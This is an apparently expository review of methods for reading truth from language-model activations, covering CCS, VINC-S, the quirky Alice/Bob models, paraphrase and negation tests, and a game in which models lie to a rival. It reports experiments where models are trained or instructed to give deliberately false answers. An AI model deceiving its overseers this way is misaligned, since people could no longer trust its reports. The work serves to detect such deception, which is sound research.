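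Normalisation is necessary because the two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Suppose one activation is 5.2 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 4.8 for "Are spiders mammals? Yes", but −5.2 for cats and −4.8 for spiders when the answer is "No". The last word accounts for nearly all the variation, so a probe could satisfy the loss by giving every "yes" text a probability near 1 and every "no" text a probability near 0. Subtracting the average for each answer, 5 for "yes" and −5 for "no", leaves +0.2 for the two true texts and −0.2 for the two false ones.

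Let *p*⁺ be the probe's probability for the "yes" text and *p*⁻ its probability for the "no" text. The loss for one question is

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. By itself, it would allow the probe to assign 0.5 to every text. The second part, the confidence term, discourages this by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities. The confidence term would not be enough by itself either, because it would be zero for a probe that assigned every text a probability of 0.

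| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To answer a question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which both estimate the probability that the answer is "yes". If they are 0.9 and 0.8, as in the second row, the average is 0.85 and the answer is "yes".

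The first and last rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort texts into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. This favours the method slightly, because random guesses scored this way on 400 test questions would average about 52%. They suggested that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels, since "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone. More seriously, later work proved that arbitrary features unrelated to truth can also satisfy the loss.

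Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models, all now at least four years old. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the models' own answers were. Its accuracy had an average standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the models' answers. The CCS loss doesn't penalize sensitivity to rewording, but training on about nine prompt templates per dataset may have had a similar effect.

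In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This clearly affected only one model, UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is weak evidence that CCS can find an answer a model is withholding. Opening questions with right answers affected the models in much the same way, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was long. The accuracy of CCS also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it read activations from the part of the network that produces the output. Burns and colleagues did not test any model that was actively lying.

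### Adding paraphrases

A simpler calculation worked nearly as well as CCS, with an accuracy of 70.1%. For each contrast pair, Burns and colleagues subtracted the normalised activations of the "no" text from those of the "yes" text. They then found the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most.

A direction here is a list of weights *w*, one for each activation, whose squares sum to one. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a text's score along that direction. If *a* is the score of the "yes" text and *b* the score of the "no" text, the variance of their difference is

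Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*).

The covariance, Cov(*a*, *b*), is positive when *a* and *b* rise and fall together and negative when one rises as the other falls. Suppose each score is +1 for half the questions and −1 for the other half. The variance of the difference is 4 if *b* is always the opposite of *a*, 2 if the two are unrelated and 0 if they are always equal. EleutherAI points out that the top principal component therefore already favours negation consistency, although the calculation doesn't explicitly include it.

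In 2023, EleutherAI built on this observation by developing VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Each training statement has a set of paraphrases, and so does its negation. VINC-S measures four quantities along a direction.

| Quantity | Definition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| *V*, variance | How much the average score of a paraphrase set varies from one proposition to another | +*αV* |
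| *W*, variance within sets | How much scores vary among paraphrases of the same statement, on average | −*βW* |
| *N*, negation | Twice the covariance between the average scores of statements and of their negations | −*γN* |
| *S*, supervision | How far apart the average scores of labelled true and labelled false statements are | +*σS* |

The researcher chooses the weights *α*, *β*, *γ* and *σ*, each zero or more, and the method looks for the direction that maximizes *αV* − *βW* − *γN* + *σS*. Raising *β* puts more weight on paraphrase invariance. Setting *β* and *σ* to zero and *α* equal to *γ* gives the principal-component method, applied to the averages of the paraphrase sets. Setting every weight except *σ* to zero gives difference-in-means, a standard labelled probe whose direction runs from the average activations of false statements to those of true ones.

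The best direction can be computed exactly. Each of the four quantities has the form *w*ᵀ*Mw*, where *M* is a matrix of variances and covariances, so the total is *w*ᵀ*Aw*, where *A* is the weighted sum of the four matrices. *A* is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction *v* that *A* only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so *Av* = *λv* for some number *λ*, called the eigenvalue.

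Any direction *w* is a mixture of these eigenvectors. If it contains them in amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the squares of these amounts sum to one, and

*w*ᵀ*Aw* = *λ*₁*c*₁² + *λ*₂*c*₂² + …

The total is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one, and it reaches that value when *w* is the matching eigenvector. Some eigenvalues may be negative because *W* and *N* are subtracted. The best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, even if a negative eigenvalue has a larger absolute value.

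This makes VINC-S more predictable to train than CCS. The result of CCS depends on its random starting point, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. VINC-S finds the best direction in one calculation. That calculation doesn't determine the direction's sign, because reversing *w* leaves the total unchanged, so EleutherAI used labelled examples to decide which end meant "true".

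### What the invariance weight can and cannot do

To see the effect of *β*, suppose a model's activations contain a truth direction and a wording direction that responds to formal language. Formality varies within each paraphrase set, because the sets mix formal and casual sentences. It also varies between propositions, because people write about some subjects more formally than others.

| Direction | Variance between propositions | Variance within paraphrase sets |
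|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Wording | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Set *α* to 1 and leave out negation and supervision. If the two directions are perpendicular and vary independently, they are eigenvectors of *A*, and their eigenvalues are 1.0 − 0.1*β* for truth and 1.5 − 1.2*β* for wording. With *β* at zero, the method picks the wording direction, 1.5 to 1.0. Truth wins when

1.0 − 0.1*β* > 1.5 − 1.2*β*,

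which means when *β* is greater than 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45.

Suppose the model also has a direction that represents the opinion of a simulated person, such as the typical author of a web page. Its variance might be 1.6 between propositions and 0.1 within paraphrase sets. The variance within paraphrase sets is plausibly low because a simulated person's answer tends to stay the same when the wording changes.

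| *β* | Truth | Wording | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.975 | 1.20 | 1.575 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −4.50 | 1.10 |

The opinion direction scores 0.6 higher than the truth direction at every value of *β*, because the invariance term lowers both scores by the same amount. The negation term would not help either, since a person who accepts a statement normally rejects its negation.

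Labels can help if some of them contradict the simulated person. If the person is wrong about half of the labelled statements, true and false statements have the same average score along the opinion direction, so *S* is zero there. If *S* is 1.0 along the truth direction, the method selects that direction once *σ* exceeds 0.6. But if the person agrees with every label, the supervision term can't separate opinion from truth, which is the human simulator problem again. Because people are right about many things, the two directions would also overlap in a real model, and the method might return a blend of both.

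### The quirky-models benchmark

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models that Mallen and colleagues built to answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob", to see whether a probe tracks the truth when the model's output does not.

Mallen and colleagues took eight language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each of 12 tasks, making 96 quirky models. Bob's errors follow simple rules that sound like real mistakes. On one task, he treats a city as the capital of its region if it is the largest city there. On another, he places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich.

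The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of each dataset, with Alice in the prompt, and applies it to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. Difficulty is judged by measures such as the size of the numbers in a sum. The test imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions, where it is honest, and want to find out what it knows on hard questions, where it may not be.

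Mallen and colleagues report their results as a share of a gap:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on final-layer activations from Alice prompts, with correct labels. The floor comes from a probe trained on final-layer activations from Bob prompts, with Bob's answers as labels. In every case, the AUROC measures how well the probe separates statements that are really true from false ones.

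The 89% recovery comes from training on Alice prompts and testing on Bob prompts, with questions of every difficulty. It is the share of the gap between the floor AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.89 that the probe recovered, not the share of answers it got right or facts it recovered. Recovering 89% of that gap gives an AUROC of about 0.85. (The ceiling matches the percentage by coincidence.) In the harder test, which trained on easy Alice questions and tested on hard Bob ones, the best probe recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79.

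| Probe | Labels used in training? | Alice to Bob, all questions | Easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 89% | 75% |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | Yes | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | Only for the sign | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component | Only for the sign | 66% | 54% |

Some individual tasks gave odd results that the averages don't show. On the capitals task, the best probe's recovery in the harder test was −103%. Bob's rule is right about so many cities that the floor (0.89) and the ceiling (0.93) were only 0.04 apart, so an AUROC of about 0.85 works out to roughly −100%. To limit the effect of such cases, Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs over the tasks before calculating the share recovered.

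A side experiment by Mallen and colleagues shows why an invariance term might be useful. Using Mistral 7B, they compared prompts written from one template with prompts written from ten or more templates in different styles. With varied templates, the share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, and the share for the top principal component fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, and the model's own answers were not much worse. The probes trained without labels had apparently picked up differences in wording. When the researchers put the varied texts inside a standard frame ending with the question "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52% and the principal component 64%.

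Mallen and colleagues acknowledge another ambiguity in training on Alice prompts. Alice's answers are both correct and what the model is about to say, so the training data can't show which of these a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded a version of Gemma 2 9B for playing well until it lied to the rival every time.

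A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the final layer. It ranked true and false values almost perfectly backwards, as it would if it had learned the answer the model was supposed to give. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true value. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the secret value, it may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

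At middle layers, Jayabahu's ally-trained probes also read the true value. This agrees with the results of Mallen and colleagues, whose probes tracked the truth best in middle layers and sometimes tracked the model's output in later ones. They therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on Alice prompts. The 89% figure depends on that choice as well as on the probe. Paraphrases would not remove the ambiguity, because rewording a question to an ally leaves the right answer and the expected answer identical.

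### Results for VINC-S

EleutherAI tested VINC-S with many combinations of weights on the transfer from easy Alice questions to hard Bob questions. The clearest comparison uses the standard frame and averages the AUROC over every layer of the models.

| Method | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference-in-means (supervision only) | 0.63 |
| Top principal component (variance and negation only) | 0.611 |

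These figures include layers that carry little information about the answer, which is partly why they are lower than the 0.79 that Mallen and colleagues report. The two sets are therefore not comparable.

VINC-S leads by only 0.018 and 0.037, and reporting the best of many settings tends to inflate a lead. It is also unclear whether invariance contributed to the lead. The best settings were all those that used variance and left out negation, including settings that gave invariance no weight. EleutherAI concluded that all the effects were small, that variance was important, that the negation term was harmful on average across all layers, and that invariance "might be slightly useful".

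The harm from the negation term is surprising because CCS depends on negation consistency. One possible cause is a mismatch that EleutherAI mentions. Contrast pairs require activations recorded after the answer "yes" or "no", but Mallen and colleagues trained the quirky models to produce an answer, not to process text that follows one. The activations may therefore be unlike any the models produced in training.

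Two other steps in the procedure may have reduced the benefit of the invariance term. Before looking for a direction, EleutherAI used a technique called LEACE to erase any information that a linear probe could use to tell which paraphrase a text was. When testing a probe, EleutherAI averaged its scores over all the paraphrases of a statement. If scores vary independently, averaging over ten paraphrases cuts the variance within sets by a factor of ten, from 1.2 to 0.12 for the wording direction in the invented case. The invariance term might help more when a probe is applied to one wording at a time.

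EleutherAI judged the project's experiments "largely unsuccessful" because they gave no evidence that any method generalised predictably better. EleutherAI still recommends trying paraphrase invariance again on more capable models. The method assumes that a model gives paraphrases roughly the same credence, as a logically consistent person would, and a stronger model is more likely to do so.

That is a reasonable argument for a retest, since the quirky models are small by current standards. In the invented case, a more coherent model's activations would vary even less along its truth direction within paraphrase sets, so a smaller *β* would be enough for the probe to favor truth over wording. But a stronger model would probably also represent a simulated person's opinions more coherently. Greater ability would then help the invariance term remove the effects of phrasing, but not tell truth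 from a stable opinion.

### Other uses of paraphrases in training

EleutherAI cites one other negative result. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. The strong model usually outperformed its teacher. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a GPT-2-level model, it typically closed about half the performance gap between them. With an extra loss term that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, it closed nearly 80% of the gap.

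In an appendix, the same researchers describe having the strong model rephrase each input and adding a loss term that penalised the model for giving different predictions for the original and the rephrased version. They found no improvement on the language datasets they selected. They call their work on this and other methods preliminary and say that better tuning might change the results.

This is only indirect evidence about VINC-S. The experiment trained the whole model on a weaker model's labels, whereas VINC-S leaves the model unchanged and looks for a direction in its activations. The term may also have failed to help because a student can satisfy it perfectly by copying its teacher's mistakes under every wording. The paper still lists consistency across prompts among the properties that a successful method should produce.

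Later projects have used parts of the same idea. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) provides software that includes CCS and a version of EleutherAI's method without the supervision term. That version is the default and trains faster than CCS. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) looks for features that stay similar across paraphrases but differ between meanings. These conditions resemble VINC-S's invariance and variance terms, though the aim isn't to find truth. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a detector to give consistent verdicts on a text before and after software translates it into another language and back. The detector reads the text itself, not the activations of the model that wrote it.

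In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to remove distracting features by changing the normalisation step. They repeated an earlier experiment in which half of the film reviews ended with one random word, such as "banana", and half with another, such as "shed". Each contrast pair labelled a review "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. CCS classified the reviews correctly only 53% of the time, because its probes often learned to detect the random word.

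This is puzzling because both texts in a pair end with the same random word. Laurito and colleagues propose as an explanation that models also represent combinations of features. For example, one such feature could be 1 for "positive" with "banana" and for "negative" with "shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. It always differs between the two texts in a pair, so a probe that reads it has a low loss but reveals only which word is present. Subtracting the averages over the whole dataset doesn't remove it, because both averages are 0.5.

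Their solution is to group similar pairs and normalise each group separately. Among the "banana" reviews, the combined feature is 1 for every "positive" text and 0 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the group's averages removes it. To avoid removing truth as well, they group the pairs by the average activations of their two texts. Every pair has one true and one false text, so the average should contain little information about which is true. This raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of the top principal component from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%.

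The new normalisation made almost no difference when the prompt asked the model for more careful answers. Laurito and colleagues tested CCS on common misconceptions, using either a plain question or an introduction saying that the answers came from Professor Smith, who had been told to research each claim and avoid myths. Accuracy rose from 66% with the plain question to 76% with the professor under the original normalisation, and from 65% to 76% under the new one. An introduction that kept the instructions but removed the professor gave 73% under the original and 74% under the new one, so the request for careful answers probably mattered more than the character. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method removes distractions but can't distinguish what a model knows from what it attributes to someone it is simulating.

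## Checking whether a probe survives rewording

Training a probe on varied wordings doesn't guarantee that its output will stay the same when the wording changes, so researchers have to test it after training. The same test works for probes trained using labels and those trained using consistency, such as CCS and VINC-S. If a probe fails, the probe may be at fault, or the model may represent the fact less clearly once the wording changes. Training a second probe on the new wording helps distinguish these causes.

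### The frozen probe and the retrained probe

The full test has five steps.

1. Collect statements known to be true or false and divide them into a training set and a test set. Keep every wording of a statement in the same set, so that no probe can succeed by recognising a statement it has already seen.
2. Train a probe on one wording of the training statements.
3. Freeze the probe, which means leaving its weights as they are, and score it on the test statements in the same style of wording.
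4. Score the frozen probe on checked rewordings of the test statements.
5. Train a new probe on rewordings of the training statements, and score it on the rewordings of the test statements.

The invented AUROCs below show how to read the results.

| Original wording | Frozen probe on rewordings | Retrained probe on rewordings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | The probe reads something that rewording leaves intact |
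| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 | The activations still separate true from false, but the frozen probe relied on surface cues |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.62 | The model's own representation has weakened, or the rewordings are faulty |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | The retraining went wrong |

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing any probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score a simple classifier can get from the text alone, without the model. On most of the true-or-false datasets Garg examined, a classifier that saw only words and letter sequences was about 50% accurate. On one set of number comparisons it was 99% accurate, so a high probe score there would be no evidence that the model represents truth.

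The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and it can fall when the input changes. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on data that contained less information about the quantity of interest. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of variation that a probe could predict fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The probe recovered slightly more of the gap between floor and ceiling than before (82%, up from 78%), so its lower score is not good evidence of a weaker representation.

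Rewording can destroy information in the same way. If a typo changes the last digit of "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", the statement becomes false but keeps the label "true", so even a perfect probe would be marked wrong for classifying it as false.

### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran the retraining part of this test on ten models and four datasets. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They then trained and tested new probes on each altered version of a dataset.

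Unlike the other changes, negation reverses the truth of a statement. "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is therefore not a paraphrase of "The earth orbits the sun", and it needs the opposite label.

Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version was to a model by its perplexity. If the model gives the words of a text probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, the perplexity is

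(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives three words in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their perplexity is 10, the same as if it had chosen each word from ten equally likely options. For one model with public training data, versions with higher perplexity contained phrases that were rarer in that data.

Haller and colleagues used a linear probe, a non-linear probe (a small neural network) and the model's own verdict. For the verdict, they asked the model whether each statement was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "correct". For Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, a dataset of simple factual statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original wording. They then fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. A more negative slope means AUROC falls faster as the text becomes less familiar to the model.

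| Model (True-False dataset) | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
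| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |

(For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's main text swaps the values for the two probes.)

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training text. Retrained probes are better evidence for this than frozen ones, because each new probe could fit the altered wording. The decline was also no less steep for facts the model could state. On only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the non-linear probe's slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on all the questions.

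The results for Llama 3.1 70B fit this conclusion less well. The non-linear probe's slope was −1.53, but the slope for the model's own verdicts was only −0.37. On MMLU the two slopes were −5.30 and −0.92. Both methods were tested on the same statements, so the model could apparently still assess many altered statements that the probe misclassified. The probe reads activations at the end of the statement, before the model is asked about it, and the model may not finish processing an awkward sentence until it gets the question. Haller and colleagues also chose the layer for each probe using the original wording, so the probes would miss information that moved to another layer.

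Slopes for different models are harder to compare. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but the scale is unclear, because a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't be below −1. If the scale depends on each model's perplexities, a model whose perplexity rises only a little will have a steep slope even when its AUROC falls by an ordinary amount.

A flat slope can also mislead, because a probe that starts near 0.5 has little room to get worse. For Gemma 3 12B on TruthfulQA, the linear probe's slope was exactly 0.00, while the non-linear probe's was −0.44 on the same statements. The linear probe may never have learned to tell true from false.

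Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the results either. Translation barely raised the perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B, yet it lowered the non-linear probe's AUROC more than the other changes did. The experiments also don't include ordinary paraphrases, because Haller and colleagues considered it too difficult to automatically generate paraphrases that kept the meaning but had unusual enough wording.

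Milder changes of wording seem to do less damage. *The Confidence Manifold* describes a test on Qwen2-7B that added openings such as "To be precise" and "Simply put" to right and wrong answers. The AUROC of a probe for correctness fell by 7.2%, from 0.998 to about 0.93. The 0.998 was measured on the probe's training answers, so some of the loss may come from overfitting. This is also an easy test, because the rest of each answer kept its original wording.

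### An honesty direction that failed on paraphrased questions

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, by Vahideh Zolfaghari, reports a much sharper fall. Zolfaghari took five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters and trained one copy of each on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then trained probes to tell the copies' activations apart. The best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.9997.

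Zolfaghari then froze the direction and applied it to 106 held-out questions, reworded in three ways.

| Model | Words replaced | Sentence restructured | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Gemma 2 2B gave similar results. With 106 examples from each copy, the score of a direction that performs at chance would have a standard error of about 0.04, so many of these scores are hard to distinguish from chance.

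Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased. But the same kind of direction had an AUROC above 0.99 for four of the five models on MMLU questions, which differ in subject and wording. It would be strange for a direction to work on other subjects but not after a few words were replaced. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, so the copies in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from those in the main experiment, which could have caused the fall. Scoring the original wordings of the 106 questions with the copies from the paraphrase test would show whether rewording was the cause.

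It is also doubtful that the direction ever measured honesty. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell the copies apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Further training of any kind evidently leaves a recognisable trace. The honesty direction was mostly separate from this trace, with a cosine similarity below 0.05, but removing the trace still made the honesty probe's predictions somewhat worse.

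Even a direction free of this trace would separate a model trained on right answers from one trained on wrong answers. The second model needn't know the right answers for this to happen, and Zolfaghari doesn't claim that it does. The fall to between 0.52 and 0.59 is therefore a warning about frozen probes, but it is little evidence about whether rewording makes a model lose its knowledge of the truth. Without a retrained probe, we can't tell whether the distinction between the copies disappeared or only moved to another direction.

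### Failures under negation

Negation tests a different part of coherence than rewording does, but it has exposed similar faults in probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on a LLaMA model's activations for affirmative statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The model had about 30 billion parameters. Depending on the layer, the probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of the negations of such statements, which is worse than guessing.

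Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53% and 60%, but that run used only 550 negated statements and more than 16,000 affirmative ones. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

Such a feature could produce scores below chance. Suppose one activation is high when a sentence pairs things that often occur together, such as Paris and France, and the word "not" leaves it unchanged. It matches the truth on affirmative statements but reverses it on negated ones, giving "Paris is not in France" a high score and "Paris is not in Spain" a low one. Garg found a version of this without using a language model. A text classifier trained on statements about cities was 35% accurate on their negations, probably because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries.

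When Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on negated statements, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. They conclude from this that the fault in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment lay with the trained probes, not the model's representation. The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the retrained probes don't establish that the model processed the negation. If nearly every training statement contains "not", a new probe can learn that familiar pairs are false, and it would get a perfect score from the activation in the example.

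A stricter test trains one probe on affirmative and negated statements in equal numbers. The feature for familiar pairs is then useless, because a familiar pair is true in half of the statements and false in the other half. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, built a classifier on this principle and report 94% accuracy on simple statements. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write the underlying model as

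activations ≈ *μ* + *τg* + *τps*.

Here *μ* is the average for the dataset, *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction *g* indicates truth in both kinds of statement, while *s* indicates truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones.

In affirmative statements, true and false differ by 2(*g* + *s*), so a difference-in-means probe uses the direction *g* + *s*. In negated statements they differ by 2(*g* − *s*). The probe's average gap between true and false negated statements is therefore

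2(*g* + *s*) · (*g* − *s*) = 2(|*g*|² − |*s*|²).

If *g* has length 1 and *s* has length 1.2, the gap is −0.88, and the probe tends to rank false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels *s* and leaves a direction along *g*.

Earlier results from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, collected by Garg, support this approach. A probe trained only on affirmative statements about cities was 75% accurate on their negations in Llama 2 13B and 37% accurate in Llama 2 70B. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about a new subject, Spanish translations. Long and colleagues found that a probe designed to separate the two directions in Gemma 2 9B also gave steadier results than an ordinary probe on statements joined by "and" or "or".

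### Measuring agreement between opposite statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, measure whether a CCS probe treats opposite statements as opposites. Each pair has a harmful statement and a safe one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They add "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, giving four probabilities: *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ for the safe statement, and *b*⁺ and *b*⁻ for the harmful one.

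Their Contradiction Index is *a*⁺*b*⁺ + *a*⁻*b*⁻. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one give 0.17, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 gives 0.5. A second measure, Polar Consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other:

½[(*a*⁺ − *b*⁻)² + (*a*⁻ − *b*⁺)²].

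This measure becomes negative if the "Yes" and "No" texts favour different members of the pair. Despite its name, it is best when small and positive, and in the example it is 0.001. Both measures stay the same if the probabilities of the two statements are swapped, so they can't show which statement the model accepts.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models on pairs formed with "not" and on a mixed set that also included pairs with independent wording. They then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the Contradiction Index differed by an average of 0.073 between the mixed set and the "not" set, and by 0.322 between the "not" set and the "ttt" set. "Not" appeared in about half of both the safe and the harmful statements, so a probe couldn't separate them just by detecting the word.

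This is good evidence that the probes were sensitive to negation. It is weaker evidence that they were robust to paraphrase, which Sadiekh and colleagues also claim, because the two example statements about women are neither rewordings of each other nor exact opposites. The probes may also have been detecting how offensive a statement was, which would separate the pairs even if the probes didn't track truth.

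### When retraining gives the wrong impression

A retrained probe can fail even when a frozen one shows that the information is still there. Jayabahu found this in a version of the game in which a model tells an ally a secret value and lies to a rival. In this version, Llama 3.1 8B followed a written instruction to deceive. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally conversations under one wording of the instruction, then tested it under 14 others, some of which also differed in strength.

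The frozen probe's AUROC on rival conversations stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. New probes, each trained on ally conversations under one of the 14 instructions, ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the new probe 0.080 on the same conversations, although both had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. Someone who had only retrained the probe might have concluded that the instruction had hidden the truth.

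As in the original game, a new probe trained only on ally conversations can learn the expected answer instead of the true value. Freezing the original probe avoids that source of variation, but a frozen probe can perform worse than a retrained one. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on a game that stated the secret value to a game where the model had to infer it, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the second game reached 1.000.

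Scores below 0.5 also need careful interpretation. Reversing a probe with an AUROC of 0.080 raises its score to 0.920, so the activations must still contain something closely related to the truth. If they didn't, the score would be close to 0.5. Jayabahu therefore argues that a score below chance doesn't by itself show that a model has lost or hidden the truth. The same reasoning applies to Levinstein and Herrmann's probes on negated statements.

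### Brittle knowledge or poor probes

Failures under negation mostly point to poor probes, since balanced training repairs much of the damage. Failures under typos and translation give stronger support to the view that knowledge is tied to wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, the retrained probes and the model's own verdicts got worse together, as we would expect if the altered statements were harder for the model to judge. In Llama 3.1 70B, the verdicts declined much less than the probes did, so the probes are more likely the problem. For ordinary paraphrases, we can't yet tell which explanation fits better, because none of these studies compares frozen and retrained probes on them.

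A decisive experiment would run both parts of the test on human-checked paraphrases and reselect the best layer for each style of wording. It would also include a probe trained on several styles and tested on a style left out of its training. If that probe worked well where one trained on a single style failed, the model would have a shared representation that the single-style probe had not picked up.

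Researchers could also ask the model to judge the same rewordings. If it judged them correctly where the probe failed, that would show the model still had the information. If both failed, the model might have lost access to the fact or misread the sentence. Asking it to restate the sentence in plain words would help show which. If the model judges the original wording correctly, but misjudges a rewording it can restate accurately, the problem is recall.

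Another check is to edit the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change under every wording. Zolfaghari tried such edits on the original questions, but the stronger ones often made the models repeat words or produce nonsense. Jayabahu trained a probe on both ally and rival conversations. It read the secret value perfectly in Gemma 2 9B, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. So a probe can read the truth reliably along a direction that has little influence on what the model says.

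## When a consistent answer is not what the model knows

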